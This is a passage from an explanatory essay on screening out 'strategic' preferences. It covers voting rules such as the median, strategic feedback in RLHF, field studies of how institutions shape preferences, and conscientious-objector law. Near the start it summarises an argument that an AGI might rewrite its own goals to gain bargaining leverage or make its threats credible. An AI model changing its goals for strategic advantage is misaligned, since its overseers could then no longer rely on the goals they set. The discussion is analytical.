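The theorem also assumes that players can adjust their choices by small amounts and are not already at a limit. A resident who already gives the highest score on a survey cannot go higher when her feelings grow slightly stronger, so a slight distortion may make no difference. More importantly, the theorem shows that an opportunity to gain exists almost everywhere, but it does not show that any actual preference arose this way. Evidence about real preferences is needed to tell how strong that pressure is compared with, say, a run of hot summers that makes people want to swim. For now, the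 incentives premise has a plausible mechanism but no measure of its strength.

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, apply similar reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI with broad abilities at or above the human level. They argue that an AGI might rewrite its own goals to bargain better, make its promises credible or resist blackmail, but only if it expected the change to serve its existing goals.

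This sounds contradictory, because an agent could apparently keep its old goals and act as if it had the new ones. Miller and colleagues reply that other agents may be able to inspect its goals directly. An AGI's promise not to hurt anyone is more convincing if it no longer wants to. They also suggest that, under fierce competition, many AGIs might give up most of what they originally wanted and converge on nearly the same goals. A filter that removed the strategic preferences of such agents would leave very little to combine.

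### Changing oneself to move an average

The survey rewarded the lakeside households directly, whether or not their neighbours gave way. In a simpler survey, five residents each state the reservoir level they want, in metres, and the district adopts the mean. Four want 4 and the fifth wants 6, so the mean is 4.4. If the fifth resident trains herself until she really wants 10, the mean rises to 5.2, which is closer to the 6 she originally wanted.

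She has gained by her original preference, since the level is now 0.8 metres from the 6 she used to want, down from 1.6. She is worse off by her new preference, because she now wants 10 metres and gets 5.2. The original preference is the one that matters for incentives, because she holds it when she decides whether to start training. Miller and colleagues use the same standard for an AGI.

The median, by contrast, is the middle answer when the district puts them in order, and it is 4 both before and after she changes. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) makes the same comparison for lying. Three people rate an AI system's response on a scale from 0 to 10, and their honest ratings are 3, 6 and 6. The mean is 5. The first person can lower it to 4, closer to her honest 3, by claiming a rating of 0, but the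 median is 6 whatever she claims.

Averaging can turn a mild disagreement into a severe one when people react to each other's inputs. *The Battling Influencers Game* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) studies people who supply training data to a system that adds up their inputs with fixed weights. If no two of them want exactly the same result, all but at most one will exaggerate as far as possible once nobody can gain by changing only their own input.

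Suppose two people answer on a scale from 0 to 6 and the system takes the mean. One wants 1 and the other wants 2. The first reports 0, and the second compensates by reporting 4, so the mean is 2. The second person gets what she wants, but only by reporting a preference in the upper half of the scale when her real one is in the lower half. Wu and colleagues treat this as misreporting. If the two people instead trained themselves to want 0 and 4, the designer would find a sincere and apparently deep conflict between people who had started out almost in agreement.

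### Changing the rule instead of judging people

A rule is strategy-proof if nobody can get a result she prefers by misreporting her preferences. Under such a rule, nobody can gain by changing her preferences either, judged by her original ones. An answer of 10 has the same effect on the count whether the resident is lying or has really come to want 10. So if the lie cannot help someone who wants 6, coming to want 10 and saying so cannot get her a result she would originally have preferred.

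*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) describes strategy-proof rules in terms of menus. Each person's menu of possible results depends only on other people's answers, and the rule gives her the result she likes best from that menu. If the other four residents want 2, 4, 6 and 8 metres, the fifth resident's menu under the median contains every level from 4 to 6. She gets 5 if she wants 5, and 6 if she wants 7. Training herself to want 10 would not change the menu.

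Averaging fails this test. If the other four residents want 4 and answers can range from 0 to 10, the fifth can move the mean anywhere from 3.2 to 5.2. If she wants 6, her best available result is 5.2, but an honest answer produces only 4.4. This gives her as much reason to change what she wants as to lie about it.

The district could therefore use the median instead of a filter. Like equal weighting, the median counts everyone without examining their motives, and the lakeside households would gain nothing from training themselves to want more.

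Using the median removes only the reward that comes from the count itself. A stubborn negotiator might still get his way outside the survey. The median also does not prevent people from changing what others want. If the resident who wants 6 pressures two of her four neighbours into wanting 6 as well, the median becomes 6. Baum's worst cases of manipulation involve changing other people's preferences, so changing the rule does not deal with them.

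The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem also limits which rules are available. If there are at least three possible outcomes and voters may rank them in any order, any voting rule that does not use chance makes one voter a dictator, prevents some outcome from ever winning, or sometimes rewards misreporting. The median avoids all three defects only on the assumption that each resident has a favourite level and likes other levels less the further they are from it. Someone who wants the reservoir either full for boating or empty for repairs, and hates anything in between, violates that assumption.

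Many of the valley's choices have no such order. Suppose the district can afford only one project, a meadow canal, public taps or a bathing beach, and chooses the one with the most votes. A resident likes the beach best and the taps second, but the beach has no chance and the other two are tied. She would gain by voting for the taps. If she came to prefer the taps, she would vote the same way and also gain by her original ranking. Most people would call that change of preference a sensible compromise, but it can fit the definition of a strategic preference, so a broad filter might catch many reasonable preferences.

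The district could get around the theorem by drawing one resident's name at random and adopting the level she wants. Each resident would then do best to answer honestly, because her answer matters only if the district draws her name. A group with a fifth of the residents would get its way a fifth of the time, but the district might be left for a year with a level that suits hardly anyone.

The median's main drawback is that it harms minorities with intense preferences. Suppose each of the four residents who want 4 metres loses 1 unit of benefit for each metre the level is off, while the fifth, who wants 6 metres, loses 10 because her well runs dry. At 4 metres she loses 20 units and the others lose nothing. At 6 metres she loses nothing and the others lose 8 units between them. The median is still 4. If the district asked residents how much they would lose and used the answers to set the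 level, it would again reward them for reporting strong feelings.

Some designs try to measure how strongly people hold their preferences by charging them for their influence, so that exaggeration costs something. In the valley, this would favour the richest residents.

### Strategic feedback in AI training

AI developers face the same choice of rules. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's possible responses, and the developer trains the model to produce the kind those people prefer. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, point out that this procedure is in effect a voting rule. Standard versions amount to the Borda count, which gives an option more points the higher each voter ranks it. Like many voting rules, it can reward misreporting.

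*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows how one person can exploit a method that maximises the total benefit to everyone who gives feedback. In its example, two people judge behaviours A and B. The first person gets a benefit of 0.5 from A and 0.75 from B, while the second gets 0.5 from A and nothing from B. If both are honest, the method chooses A because its total benefit is 1, compared with 0.75 for B.

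But the first person can pretend to dislike the feature of A that the second person values. A then appears worthless to her in her feedback, so its apparent total drops to 0.5. The method chooses B, which raises her real benefit from 0.5 to 0.75 and leaves the second person with nothing. The result would be the same if she sincerely came to dislike what the second person values. Her preference would then look spiteful, although it had arisen because it benefited her. Harsanyi's filter for antisocial preferences might remove it, but she could have chosen a less hostile distortion with the same effect.

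A strategy-proof method would stop this, but it can reduce the total benefit. Kleine Buening and colleagues use the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to prove that, in the worst case, any strategy-proof RLHF method with k people achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total benefit. This can happen because a strategy-proof method may have to follow one person whom everyone else disagrees with, or choose between two options that are nearly worthless to everyone. They make no assumptions about which combinations of behaviour are possible, so the bound need not describe a typical case.

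They get much better results by assuming that the developer can adjust each relevant feature of the model's behaviour independently. The developer can then estimate each person's values, take the median for each feature, and choose the behaviour that does best under the least favourable estimates consistent with the data. Estimation errors leave some room for manipulation, but the possible gain shrinks as each person supplies more comparisons that cover the range of possible behaviour. The model also approaches the best total as the number of people and the amount of data grow.

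The second result depends on the median of people's values settling close to the mean as the population grows, which does not always happen. If the valley had a thousand copies of each of the five residents, the median would still be 4 and the mean 4.4. A larger population does not solve the problem of an intense minority if the minority grows in proportion.

Other work keeps averaging but changes how much each person counts. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, adjust people's weights over time so that honest feedback becomes their best strategy. The method also gradually identifies whose feedback is most accurate. *LLM* stands for large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) gives a related reason to avoid the median. The median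 never gives full weight to the most accurate worker, so it keeps making avoidable errors however long the process runs.

Both approaches assume that the question has a correct answer. That is reasonable when people are asked which of two summaries contains a mistake. But when a landowner and a tenant disagree about how much a flooded meadow matters, neither is more accurate than the other. A district that weighted residents by accuracy would have to choose whose values to use as the benchmark, which would bring back the discretion it was trying to avoid.

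Wojtowicz and colleagues propose methods that work without a correct answer. They assume that a person's benefit from a decision is a weighted sum of the decision's features, with weights that differ from person to person. One of their strategy-proof methods takes a separate vote on each choice between two actions that the system will face. Each person can only pick a side, so nobody can gain by exaggerating how strongly they feel. They also prove that a single model can approximate, to any desired precision, the average effects of drawing a person at random and following her preferences. This avoids some of the risk of a single draw because the model spreads the influence across many decisions.

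Developers could also train an aggregation rule to resist manipulation instead of proving that it does. An and Du warn that this training relies on a search for profitable misreports, which can miss some. A rule may therefore seem safe until someone searches harder. The median is more practical for a public body in one respect, because residents can check the reasoning themselves.

### How a filter can favour a group without intent

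A district may still want a filter if it needs to count how strongly people hold their preferences, or has to choose among options for which the median doesn't work. Conitzer and colleagues ask whether an ability to correct people's preferences could be "abused to intentionally remove inconvenient feedback". That danger is real, but a filter can have much the same effect even when nobody abuses it.

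In an invented example, two groups have 1,000 people each, and one group is established while the other is newly organised. In each group, 100 people hold strategic preferences. The designer knows nothing about the groups' politics and applies the same test to everybody. The test looks for preferences that are recent and expressed in a coordinated way, since the lakeside households' preferences had both features. It correctly flags 80% of the strategic preferences in each group. But recency and coordination are also normal in a new movement, so the test wrongly flags 40% of the new group's other 900 members and only 5% of the established group's.

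The filter correctly removes 80 people from the established group and wrongly removes 45, which leaves 875. It correctly removes 80 from the new group and wrongly removes 360, which leaves 560, so an equal split becomes 61 to 39. If the district decides by majority, the established group wins every question on which the two groups disagree. The new group would have needed about 61% of the population before filtering to equal the established group afterwards.

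Each group had the same number of strategic preferences, so those preferences had not tilted the balance between the groups, and the filter creates the whole imbalance in this example. The test flags 44% of the new group and 12.5% of the established one. A designer who assumed the flags were correct would conclude that strategic preferences were far more common among newcomers and that the imbalance was justified. But 82% of the people the test flags in the new group do not have a strategic preference.

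The imbalance comes entirely from the difference in wrongful flags. The table varies the new group's rate and leaves everything else alone.

| Rate of wrongful flags in the new group | People left in the new group | New group's share of everyone left |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 875 | 50% |
| 10% | 830 | 49% |
| 20% | 740 | 46% |
| 40% | 560 | 39% |

The bias disappears at 5%, the rate for the established group. It would also disappear if the test wrongly flagged 40% of the non-strategic members of both groups, but the district would then wrongly exclude 720 people instead of 405. A filter can therefore treat groups equally while judging individuals very inaccurately.

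The example makes the filter look better by assuming that the test detects strategic preferences equally well in both groups. An established group's strategic preferences may be generations old, and a test for recency would tend to miss them. If it flagged only 20% of them, the established group would keep 935 people and the split would be about 63 to 37.

The bias could also favour new groups. A test that looked for a financial interest in the outcome might wrongly flag more landowners, whose hay depends on the water, than tenants who want to swim. The arithmetic supports the bias premise only for criteria that are more common among non-strategic members of new groups than among those of established groups, as recency and coordination plausibly are. The example cannot show whether real screening bodies rely on such criteria or how unevenly their errors fall.

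A biased filter can leave the groups with equal numbers, so comparing those numbers can mislead a district that is checking for bias. Suppose the original error rates hold and 52% of the established group's preferences are strategic, while the new group's figure is still 10%. The filter would leave 560 people in each group, whereas a perfect filter would leave 480 in the established group and 900 in the new one. The district needs to compare error rates, which requires knowing which preferences really were strategic. It would have to investigate a sample of people far more thoroughly than the filter does, using evidence other than recency and coordination.

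Selecting raters by a criterion that seems neutral, such as consistency, can change a collective judgment. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examines data from AI training in which people rated how harmful various texts were, and measures how inconsistent each person's ratings were. The more consistent raters judged the texts to be more harmful on average, so selecting for consistency also favours people who tend to see more harm in them.

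In simulations that drew five raters at a time, keeping only the more consistent half changed the majority's verdict on 17 texts, and keeping only the less consistent half changed it on 11. The paper presents this as a reason to account for inconsistency when combining ratings. That may well be right if inconsistent raters are careless, but it is less clear if some of them are torn between two reasonable views. The result shows that a designer can change the outcome by choosing which raters to trust, even when the criterion doesn't mention their beliefs. It does not show that filters favour established groups, because nobody was screening for strategy and the raters were not organised groups.

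## Field studies and experiments: how preferences form and how motives are judged

The Heifetz theorem gives a reason to expect preferences to drift towards whatever is advantageous, but it does not show how far real preferences have drifted. To study this, researchers compare people who live under different rules of property, work or government and see whether they come to want different things. Separate experiments test how well people judge one another's motives, which is relevant to the bias premise.

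### What institutions do to preferences

*Endogenous Preferences* (Bowles, 1998) reviews the evidence that markets, firms and other economic institutions change what people want. Economists call a preference endogenous when the system they are studying helps to produce it. Bowles counts any lasting reason for acting as a preference, so the term covers values and habits as well as tastes. He distinguishes a change in what people do from a change in what they want. A tenant who waters her garden at night because water is cheaper then is responding to a price. If she still prefers to garden at night a year after the discount ends, the price has changed her preference.

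Bowles describes five ways institutions can shape preferences: they influence how people see a choice, whether people act for a reward or for the activity's own sake, which social norms survive, what tasks people spend their days on, and how children learn their values. He admits that little of the evidence would convince a determined sceptic, though he finds most of these effects plausible.

Some of the better evidence on how preferences form comes from studies of work. Melvin Kohn and his collaborators surveyed male employees in the United States, Japan and Poland, and found that men who directed their own work also valued self-direction more in their leisure and in their children. Independent-minded men might choose such jobs, so Kohn's group also followed people over time. They found that personality affected the job and that the job had a robust effect on personality. Robert Karasek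 studied Swedish workers between 1968 and 1974, when employers were experimenting with job design. Workers whose jobs became more passive also became more passive in their leisure and in politics, while those whose jobs became more active became more active in both.

If a dull job can make someone politically passive, as Karasek's result suggests, then the tenants' silence before they had a union may owe as much to their circumstances as their demands do now. A designer who treats the silence as natural and the demands as manufactured overlooks how circumstances may have produced the silence too.

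The people around someone also influence what they value. Robert Edgerton found that herding peoples valued independence more than farming peoples did. But farmers in mostly herding tribes valued it almost twice as much as farmers in mostly farming tribes, so people's own livelihood cannot fully explain how much they value it.

Bowles thinks that people acquire most preferences much as they acquire an accent, without aiming at anything. He uses a simple model to show how copying can keep a preference alive even when it does not pay. Suppose a share p of the population holds preference x and everyone else holds preference y. Each preference spreads faster if its holders do well, and also if it is common. The shares stop changing when

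ασ(p − k)/(1 − α) = b_y − b_x

where b_x and b_y are the average benefits to holders of each preference, α is the weight on conformity, σ is the strength of its pull, and k is the share at which conformity favours neither. If α and k are 0.5 and σ is 1, an 80% share for x is in balance when its holders do worse than the others by 0.3. Landowners might therefore go on loving flooded meadows long after the hay stopped being worth the trouble.

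Bowles's evidence supports the claim that institutions influence a great many preferences, often through habit, daily tasks and imitation. This differs slightly from the incentives premise, because an advantage in dealings with others is only one possible cause of those preferences.

Bowles also reports an experiment that complicates the case for replacing a filter with a strategy-proof rule. Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer had groups of five decide how much to contribute to a common fund. In the standard game, each player earned most by contributing nothing. In a modified game, a random assignment of payoffs made the largest contribution the best choice even for a selfish player. Each group played one of the two games for eight rounds, and then all groups played the standard game for seven more. Among the groups that could talk beforehand, those that had started with the modified game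 contributed significantly less in these later rounds than those that had played the standard game throughout, and they gave less weight to fairness.

Frohlich and Oppenheimer's explanation is that players who could rely on self-interest had no practice in being fair. A district that used the median might likewise give neighbours a reason to be honest but less reason to think about each other's needs. This is speculative, because choosing a water level differs from contributing to a fund. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes (2011), in *Economic incentives and social preferences*, surveyed 50 experiments and found that incentives often interact with people's concern for others, sometimes weakening it and sometimes working alongside it.

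### Land titles near Buenos Aires

People who own property differ in many ways from people who don't, so comparing the two groups' values is a poor way to learn what ownership does. A much better comparison arose by accident in Argentina. In 1981, about 1,800 families occupied wasteland on the outskirts of Buenos Aires. They thought the state owned it, but it consisted of thirteen tracts with different private owners. In 1984, the province passed a law expropriating the owners so that it could give the land to the occupants.

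Eight owners accepted compensation, and the families on their tracts received legal titles between 1989 and 1991. Five owners went to court instead. One of them eventually settled, which led to more titles in 1997 and 1998, but the other four cases went on longer. The families could not have known what the owners would do when they chose their plots, so luck largely determined who got a title.

Di Tella, Galiani and Schargrodsky (2004) used a 2003 survey in *Property Rights and Beliefs*, an early draft of their study. They analysed 313 households that had arrived before the owners made their decisions, and had a polling firm ask residents of greater Buenos Aires the same questions.

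| Answer | Without title | With title | Greater Buenos Aires |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can succeed without the support of a large group | 32.2% | 43.9% | 44% |
| Money is important for happiness | 48.7% | 67.0% | 67.1% |
| People who make an effort end up better off | 73.7% | 78.5% | 72.6% |
| Other people can be trusted | 29.5% | 41.3% | 47.6% |

With one point for each of these answers, households without a title averaged 1.84 in the draft and those with one averaged 2.30, compared with 2.34 in the wider city. Adjusting for income, education and house size made little difference to the draft's results. The published version, *The Formation of Beliefs* (2007), reports a difference of 20% between the two groups of squatters, somewhat smaller than in the draft.

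The first answer is especially relevant to the valley. Families without titles were more likely to think that success requires a large group, which is roughly what a union organiser would tell them. A designer might attribute that belief to the organiser when insecure housing had produced it. Similarly, the landowners might be confident that they can manage alone because their property is secure. Neither group's preferences can serve as a baseline unaffected by circumstances.

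However, the study measures beliefs more than wants. Views on trust and the rewards of effort are beliefs about how the world works, and only the question about money comes close to measuring what people value. The survey also doesn't show why land titles had this effect. Di Tella and colleagues consider two broad explanations. Owners may have different experiences and learn from them, or people may adopt whatever beliefs are convenient. In one theory of the second kind, people convince themselves that effort is rewarded because believing it helps them work harder. Even then, the belief would not be strategic, because it would help its holder without giving her leverage over anyone.

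The study also cannot show whose beliefs changed. About 41 of every 100 households with a title said that other people can be trusted, compared with about 30 of every 100 without one. If a title never made anyone less trusting, it accounts for the trust of roughly 12 of those 41 households, and the others would have been trusting anyway. A filter that removed all 41 would wrongly remove most of them, but the survey provides no way to remove only the 12, because all 41 gave the same answer.

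Such evidence cannot establish that circumstances shape every preference equally. On the question about effort, for example, Di Tella and colleagues found a difference of only 4.8 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. But the draft's standard errors imply a margin of roughly 9.5 points either way, so land titles could have had no effect on this belief or one as large as their effect on trust.

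*Property Rights and Trust*, a summary from the governance research network EGAP, describes a randomised study in which property rights also increased trust, in this case within months. The effects on altruism and fairness were very small, and many were statistically indistinguishable from zero. Secure property seems able to change some attitudes quickly while barely affecting others, which is another reason not to assume that circumstances shape all preferences equally.

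### East and West Germany

Germany's division exposed people to different institutions for much longer. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2007), in *Goodbye Lenin (or Not?)*, found that after reunification, East Germans favoured state intervention more than West Germans did. The effect was especially strong among older people, who had lived under Communism for longer.

Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln found that the gap remained after they controlled for economic factors, so it does not seem to exist only because East Germans expected to gain more from redistribution. *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences*, a summary from the American economic research organisation NBER, gives two other possible causes. Schools may have taught people the virtues of Communism, or people may have got used to a large public sector. In either case, the regime would have shaped the preference without making it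 strategic.

The working-paper version, *Good bye Lenin (or not?)* (2005), estimated that the two populations' preferences would take one to two generations to converge. A later study, *Good Bye Lenin Revisited*, found that 27 years after reunification, East Germans still favoured redistribution more than West Germans did, and that convergence had slowed considerably. Evidence from people born after reunification suggests that parents passed their preferences on to children who never lived under Communism.

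These findings give some support to two earlier objections to tests for strategic preferences. The East Germans' preference for state support would pass a persistence test because it outlasted the regime by decades. Their children's preference would pass an origin test that covered only a person's own lifetime, because the children never experienced the regime. A strategic preference that a group has held for generations could plausibly survive in the same way, although the German studies do not test that.

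Particular institutions shaped West Germans' preferences too. The two populations had lived apart for 45 years, but after 1990 the western system continued and the eastern one ended. A designer looking for preferences shaped by a peculiar regime could easily have examined only the easterners, because the western institutions now looked like normal life. The landowners have the same advantage over the tenants, because the arrangements that formed their preferences are still in place.

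Two parts of a country can differ in many ways besides their economic systems, which weakens the German comparison. This is less of a problem in the Argentine study, because the squatters lived close together and were similar when they arrived. Still, both studies show that institutions change average attitudes, and the German one shows that the change can last. Together they make it fairly credible that people's economic and political circumstances partly shape many of their values, which is a broad form of the incentives premise. Neither study measures how much of any preference comes from the leverage it brings.

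### Reading other people's motives

A designer working from survey answers and minutes has to infer why people want what they want. In *The disparity between the actual and assumed power of self-interest*, Miller and Ratner (1998) found that people overestimate how much self-interest drives others. Participants overestimated how much payment would affect people's willingness to donate blood and, in another study, how much being a smoker influenced people's views on smoking policy. In *Self-interest Is Overestimated*, Brick, Fillon and colleagues (2021) replicated both findings in preregistered studies.

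An invented example shows how this error could lead to wrongful exclusions. Suppose 60 of every 100 landowners who sell hay want a large spring flow, compared with 50 of every 100 otherwise identical landowners who sell none. Selling hay then explains the support of about 10 of the 60. A designer who assumes that only 20 of the 100 hay sellers would want the flow if they had no hay to sell will attribute the support of 40 to self-interest, and will be wrong about 30 of them.

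Overestimating self-interest need not favour established groups. A designer who exaggerated the power of money would probably be harder on the landowners, while one looking for signs of political influence might be harder on the tenants. The experiments support the worry that designers will make this error, but which group it hurts depends on whose interests are most visible.

When people have several motives, observers may focus on the least attractive one. *The Worst-Motive Fallacy* reports an experiment in which 323 participants read stories about characters with more than one motive and expected them to act on the worst. The tenants' minutes might contain fifty remarks about hot flats and children who cannot swim, and one tactical remark about being harder to ignore. A designer with the same tendency would give the tactical remark far too much weight.

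People are more suspicious of the motives of those they disagree with. Reeder, Pryor and colleagues (2005), in *On Attributing Negative Motives to Others Who Disagree With Our Opinions*, found that opponents of a war saw more selfish motives behind it than its supporters did. The same bias appeared when respondents judged the motives of ordinary citizens, and on other issues such as abortion and gay marriage. It was mainly confined to people highly involved in the issue. *Why Disagreement Obstructs Constructive Dialogue* reports four studies in which people with strong moral convictions about an issue tended to see their opponents as less morally motivated than themselves, and trusted them less as a result.

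A designer with no stake in the reservoir might therefore do better than one who had spent years arguing about it, but the people who know enough about the valley's water to write the criteria have probably been part of that argument.

### Why good intentions may not help

*The Bias Blind Spot*, by Pronin, Lin and Ross, gives a reason to doubt that a designer who knows about these errors will avoid them just by trying to be careful. In their surveys, people rated themselves as less affected by various biases than the average American, classmates in a seminar, or fellow travellers at an airport. When the researchers followed up with some of the participants who had rated themselves as better than average, those participants insisted that their self-assessments were accurate and objective.

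Pronin, Gilovich and Ross (2004), in *Objectivity in the eye of the beholder*, reviewed the evidence for this asymmetry. One reason is that people trust their own introspection about what influenced them more than other people's. A biased person may look inward, find no bias and conclude there was none, but he gives less credit to opponents who sincerely report the same about themselves.

In the valley, this could favour whichever group the designer came from. Suppose he grew up on a farm with flooded meadows. He can examine his own attachment to them and find only affection, and may then assume the other landowners feel the same. He can't examine the tenants' feelings in the same way, so he judges their motives by the fact that they organised. If he had grown up in a rented flat, he might sympathise with the tenants and see the landowners as people protecting an asset.

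That provides a mechanism for the bias premise only if designers tend to come from established groups or share their outlook. This assumption seems reasonable for a water district whose board has included landowners for decades, but less so for an outside consultant or a new agency staffed by former campaigners.

### Reformers and defenders of the status quo

In *Defending the Status Quo*, Keltner and Robinson (1997) surveyed English professors who wanted either to preserve or to change the literary status quo. They predicted that the traditionalists, who represented established power, would judge their opponents less accurately, and that people would stereotype the reformers as extremists. Both groups overestimated how far apart their views were.

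In *Defending or Challenging the Status Quo*, Bäck and Lindholm (2014) tested how defenders and challengers of the status quo judged each other, and found that the challengers were the more biased judges. However, other work they cite fits the bias premise well. It found that people judged challengers to be less reasonable, less flexible and more extreme than defenders. They also cite evidence that people may accuse advocates of change of acting mainly from self-interest.

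In their first study, Bäck and Lindholm asked 311 Swedish secondary-school students whether teachers should be allowed to confiscate disruptive mobile phones. Teachers could not do so under the status quo, so the 100 students who wanted the change were the challengers and the 208 who opposed it were the defenders. Both groups rated people on each side from 1 to 7 on how far they had thought about the issue carefully and independently, which Bäck and Lindholm called rationality. They also rated how far friends, family and fear of disapproval had influenced those people, which Bäck and Lindholm called externality.

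Challengers rated their own side's rationality at 5.15 and their opponents' at 4.19, while defenders rated their own side's at 4.92 and their opponents' at 4.72. Challengers also thought that outside influences had affected their opponents (3.63) much more than their allies (2.66). Defenders rated this influence at 2.96 for opponents and 2.82 for allies, a difference that was not statistically significant.

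The externality questions resemble an origin test because they concern how far social pressure produced a preference, so it matters that the students who wanted change more readily explained their opponents' preferences this way. The pattern recurred in two further studies, with 135 and 109 participants, which also covered other issues. In those studies, Bäck and Lindholm manipulated whether participants thought they were in the majority or the minority, and this made no difference.

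This is evidence against the simplest version of the bias premise, in which defenders of existing arrangements are especially suspicious of newcomers. It does not count against a version in which defenders are only mildly biased but hold most of the power, because a small bias in the person who decides which preferences are strategic can matter more than a large one in someone who has no say. The students also chose their own positions. People who choose to challenge an established rule may already feel more strongly than people who are content with it, which may explain some of the difference.

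None of these experiments directly compares a newly organised group with an established one. A group that challenges the status quo isn't necessarily new, since a landowners' association founded a century ago may campaign to change a rule. A direct test would give judges identical evidence about two groups' motives but vary how long each group had existed. It could also vary how complete each group's records were. The judges in these experiments were people, so the results don't show how a language model would sort the same evidence.

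The student ratings suggest that the make-up of a panel could matter a great deal. Suppose a panel judged two groups as those students did, and averaged its members' ratings for rationality. A panel of only defenders would rate the defenders' side 0.20 points higher. If one member in five were a challenger, the averages would be almost equal, at 4.81 for the challengers' side and 4.77 for the defenders'. If three in five were challengers, the challengers' side would lead by about half a point. With the ratings from the second study, the averages would be equal if about one member in three were a challenger. The exact proportions depend on Swedish teenagers' opinions about phones, but a district could take the general lesson that balanced judgments may not require equal numbers from each side.

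## Courts and agencies that have screened claims by motive

The Swedish students lost nothing if they misjudged each other's motives. Draft boards, asylum offices and regulators have made similar judgments that could send someone to prison, decide where a person may live or influence national policy. Their records show which tests officials tried, whom those tests left out and why some tests did not last.

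### The draft law of 1917

An exemption from military service gives people a strong reason to object to war. A young man who wants to avoid the draft could pretend to be a pacifist, which is strategic misreporting. He could also read pacifist books until they persuaded him, and so acquire a sincere conviction for the sake of the exemption.

In 1917, the United States judged conscientious objectors' claims by the religious organisation they belonged to. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's account in *United States v. Seeger* (1965), that year's draft law covered objectors affiliated with a "well recognized religious sect or organization" that was already "organized and existing" and whose creed forbade its members to take part in war. They still had to enter the armed forces, but could serve outside combat. Marblestone, writing in a law journal, lists the Quakers, Mennonites and Amish among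 the sects that qualified.

Boards could apply the rule without questioning anyone about his conscience, and a church that had opposed war for generations could not have adopted its creed to escape this draft. But the rule was a poor guide to what individuals believed. A man who had grown up among Quakers and no longer cared about their teaching could qualify, while a Catholic or a socialist who would rather go to prison than fight could not. Members of a pacifist group founded in response to the war could not qualify either, however sincere they were, because the group was too new.

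The 1917 law resembles the mechanical rule under which the water district would discount any preference less than five years old. But the law's test was based on the age of the organisation rather than how long the person had held the conviction, so a recent convert to an old church could do better than a lifelong pacifist who didn't belong to one.

The law on conscientious objection favoured groups whose objection to war the government already recognised, which fits the claim that screening by motive favours established groups. But it did not favour powerful groups. The Amish and Mennonites were small minorities, and the far larger Catholic Church did not qualify because its teaching permits some wars. A group can therefore be established, in the sense that the government already recognises its objection, without having much influence over anything else.

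In December 1917, the Secretary of War went beyond the sect rule by instructing that "personal scruples against war" should count as conscientious objection. This admitted more sincere people but made the screening much harder. In *Ehlert v. United States*, Justice William O. Douglas quotes an account of the difficulty of distinguishing conscience from support for "more or less novel social or political theories". That wording makes novelty a reason for suspicion, since a Quaker's theory about war was also social and political but was already well established.

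Congress dropped the membership requirement in 1940 and instead required that a person's objection come from "religious training and belief". Justice John Marshall Harlan later explained that formal affiliation does not measure how intensely someone believes, and that many nominal church members do not share their church's ethics. In 1948, Congress defined religious belief as belief in a relation to a Supreme Being, excluding "essentially political, sociological, or philosophical" views and a "merely personal moral code".

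### What counted as a conviction

Daniel Seeger preferred to leave open whether he believed in a Supreme Being. He described his position as a religious faith in a purely ethical creed and cited Plato, Aristotle and Spinoza. The officials who reviewed his conscientious objector claim found him sincere but denied it solely because he lacked the required belief, and a court convicted him of refusing induction.

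The Supreme Court sided with Seeger in 1965. It read the draft law's exemption to cover any sincere and meaningful belief that fills a place in a person's life parallel to that of God in the life of someone who clearly qualifies. It also refused to distinguish convictions that come from within a person from those he experiences as an outside command, agreeing with the lower court that this distinction was impossible to make in practice. In no other draft case did a court come closer to rejecting a test of a belief's origin on the ground that nobody could apply it.

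In *Welsh v. United States* (1970), four justices of the U.S. Supreme Court held that purely moral beliefs can qualify a person as a conscientious objector if they are held with the strength of traditional religious convictions. Elliott Welsh had crossed out the words "my religious training and" on his application form, and later said that he had formed his beliefs by reading history and sociology. Justice Harlan supplied the fifth vote. He thought that his colleagues had rewritten the statute, but also that the Constitution did not allow Congress to exempt religious objectors and leave out secular ones.

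Seeger and Welsh both came to oppose war only in the years after they registered for the draft. A strategic-preference filter designed to catch recent, advantageous convictions would have flagged both men, but the justices did not treat the timing as evidence against either.

The opinion also allows mixed motives. Welsh had written to his board that the military wasted human and material resources, which is a political argument. The four justices replied that the law excludes only people whose beliefs are not deeply held and people whose objection rests "solely upon considerations of policy, pragmatism, or expediency". The tactical remark in the tenants' minutes would not disqualify them under that standard, because they also have hot flats and children who cannot swim. The lakeside households would probably qualify too. They acquired their anguish because it was expedient, but it is now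 intense and they would feel it whether or not it benefited them.

Welsh explained that he had not called his beliefs religious because he wanted "to be perfectly honest" and assumed that the hearing officer meant the word in its conventional sense. The court of appeals held that the board could take him at his word, and upheld his conviction, which carried a three-year prison sentence. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction because few applicants know how broadly the law uses the word "religious", so an applicant's denial that his beliefs are religious is weak evidence of whether he qualifies. An applicant with a good lawyer would have known to describe such beliefs as religious.

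### Testing sincerity without testing truth

The draft cases depend on a rule from the mail fraud case *United States v. Ballard* (1944). The defendants led the I Am movement, a new religious group whose leader claimed to heal people. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Ballard* explains that the Supreme Court ruled that courts cannot examine whether religious beliefs are true. The trial judge had let the jury consider only whether the defendants honestly held theirs. In *Seeger* (1965), the Court applied the same distinction to draft boards, which may not question whether a belief is true but must decide in every case whether the applicant truly holds it.

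This division would let a designer screen preferences without judging whether they are good, but she would still have to decide whom to believe. Justice Robert Jackson dissented in *Ballard* partly because he doubted that jurors can separate what a person believes from what they themselves find believable. If he was right, members of a strange new faith will seem less sincere than members of a familiar one who offer the same evidence. Jackson argued from experience, without data on verdicts, but his worry fits the experiments in which people doubted the motives of those who disagreed with them.

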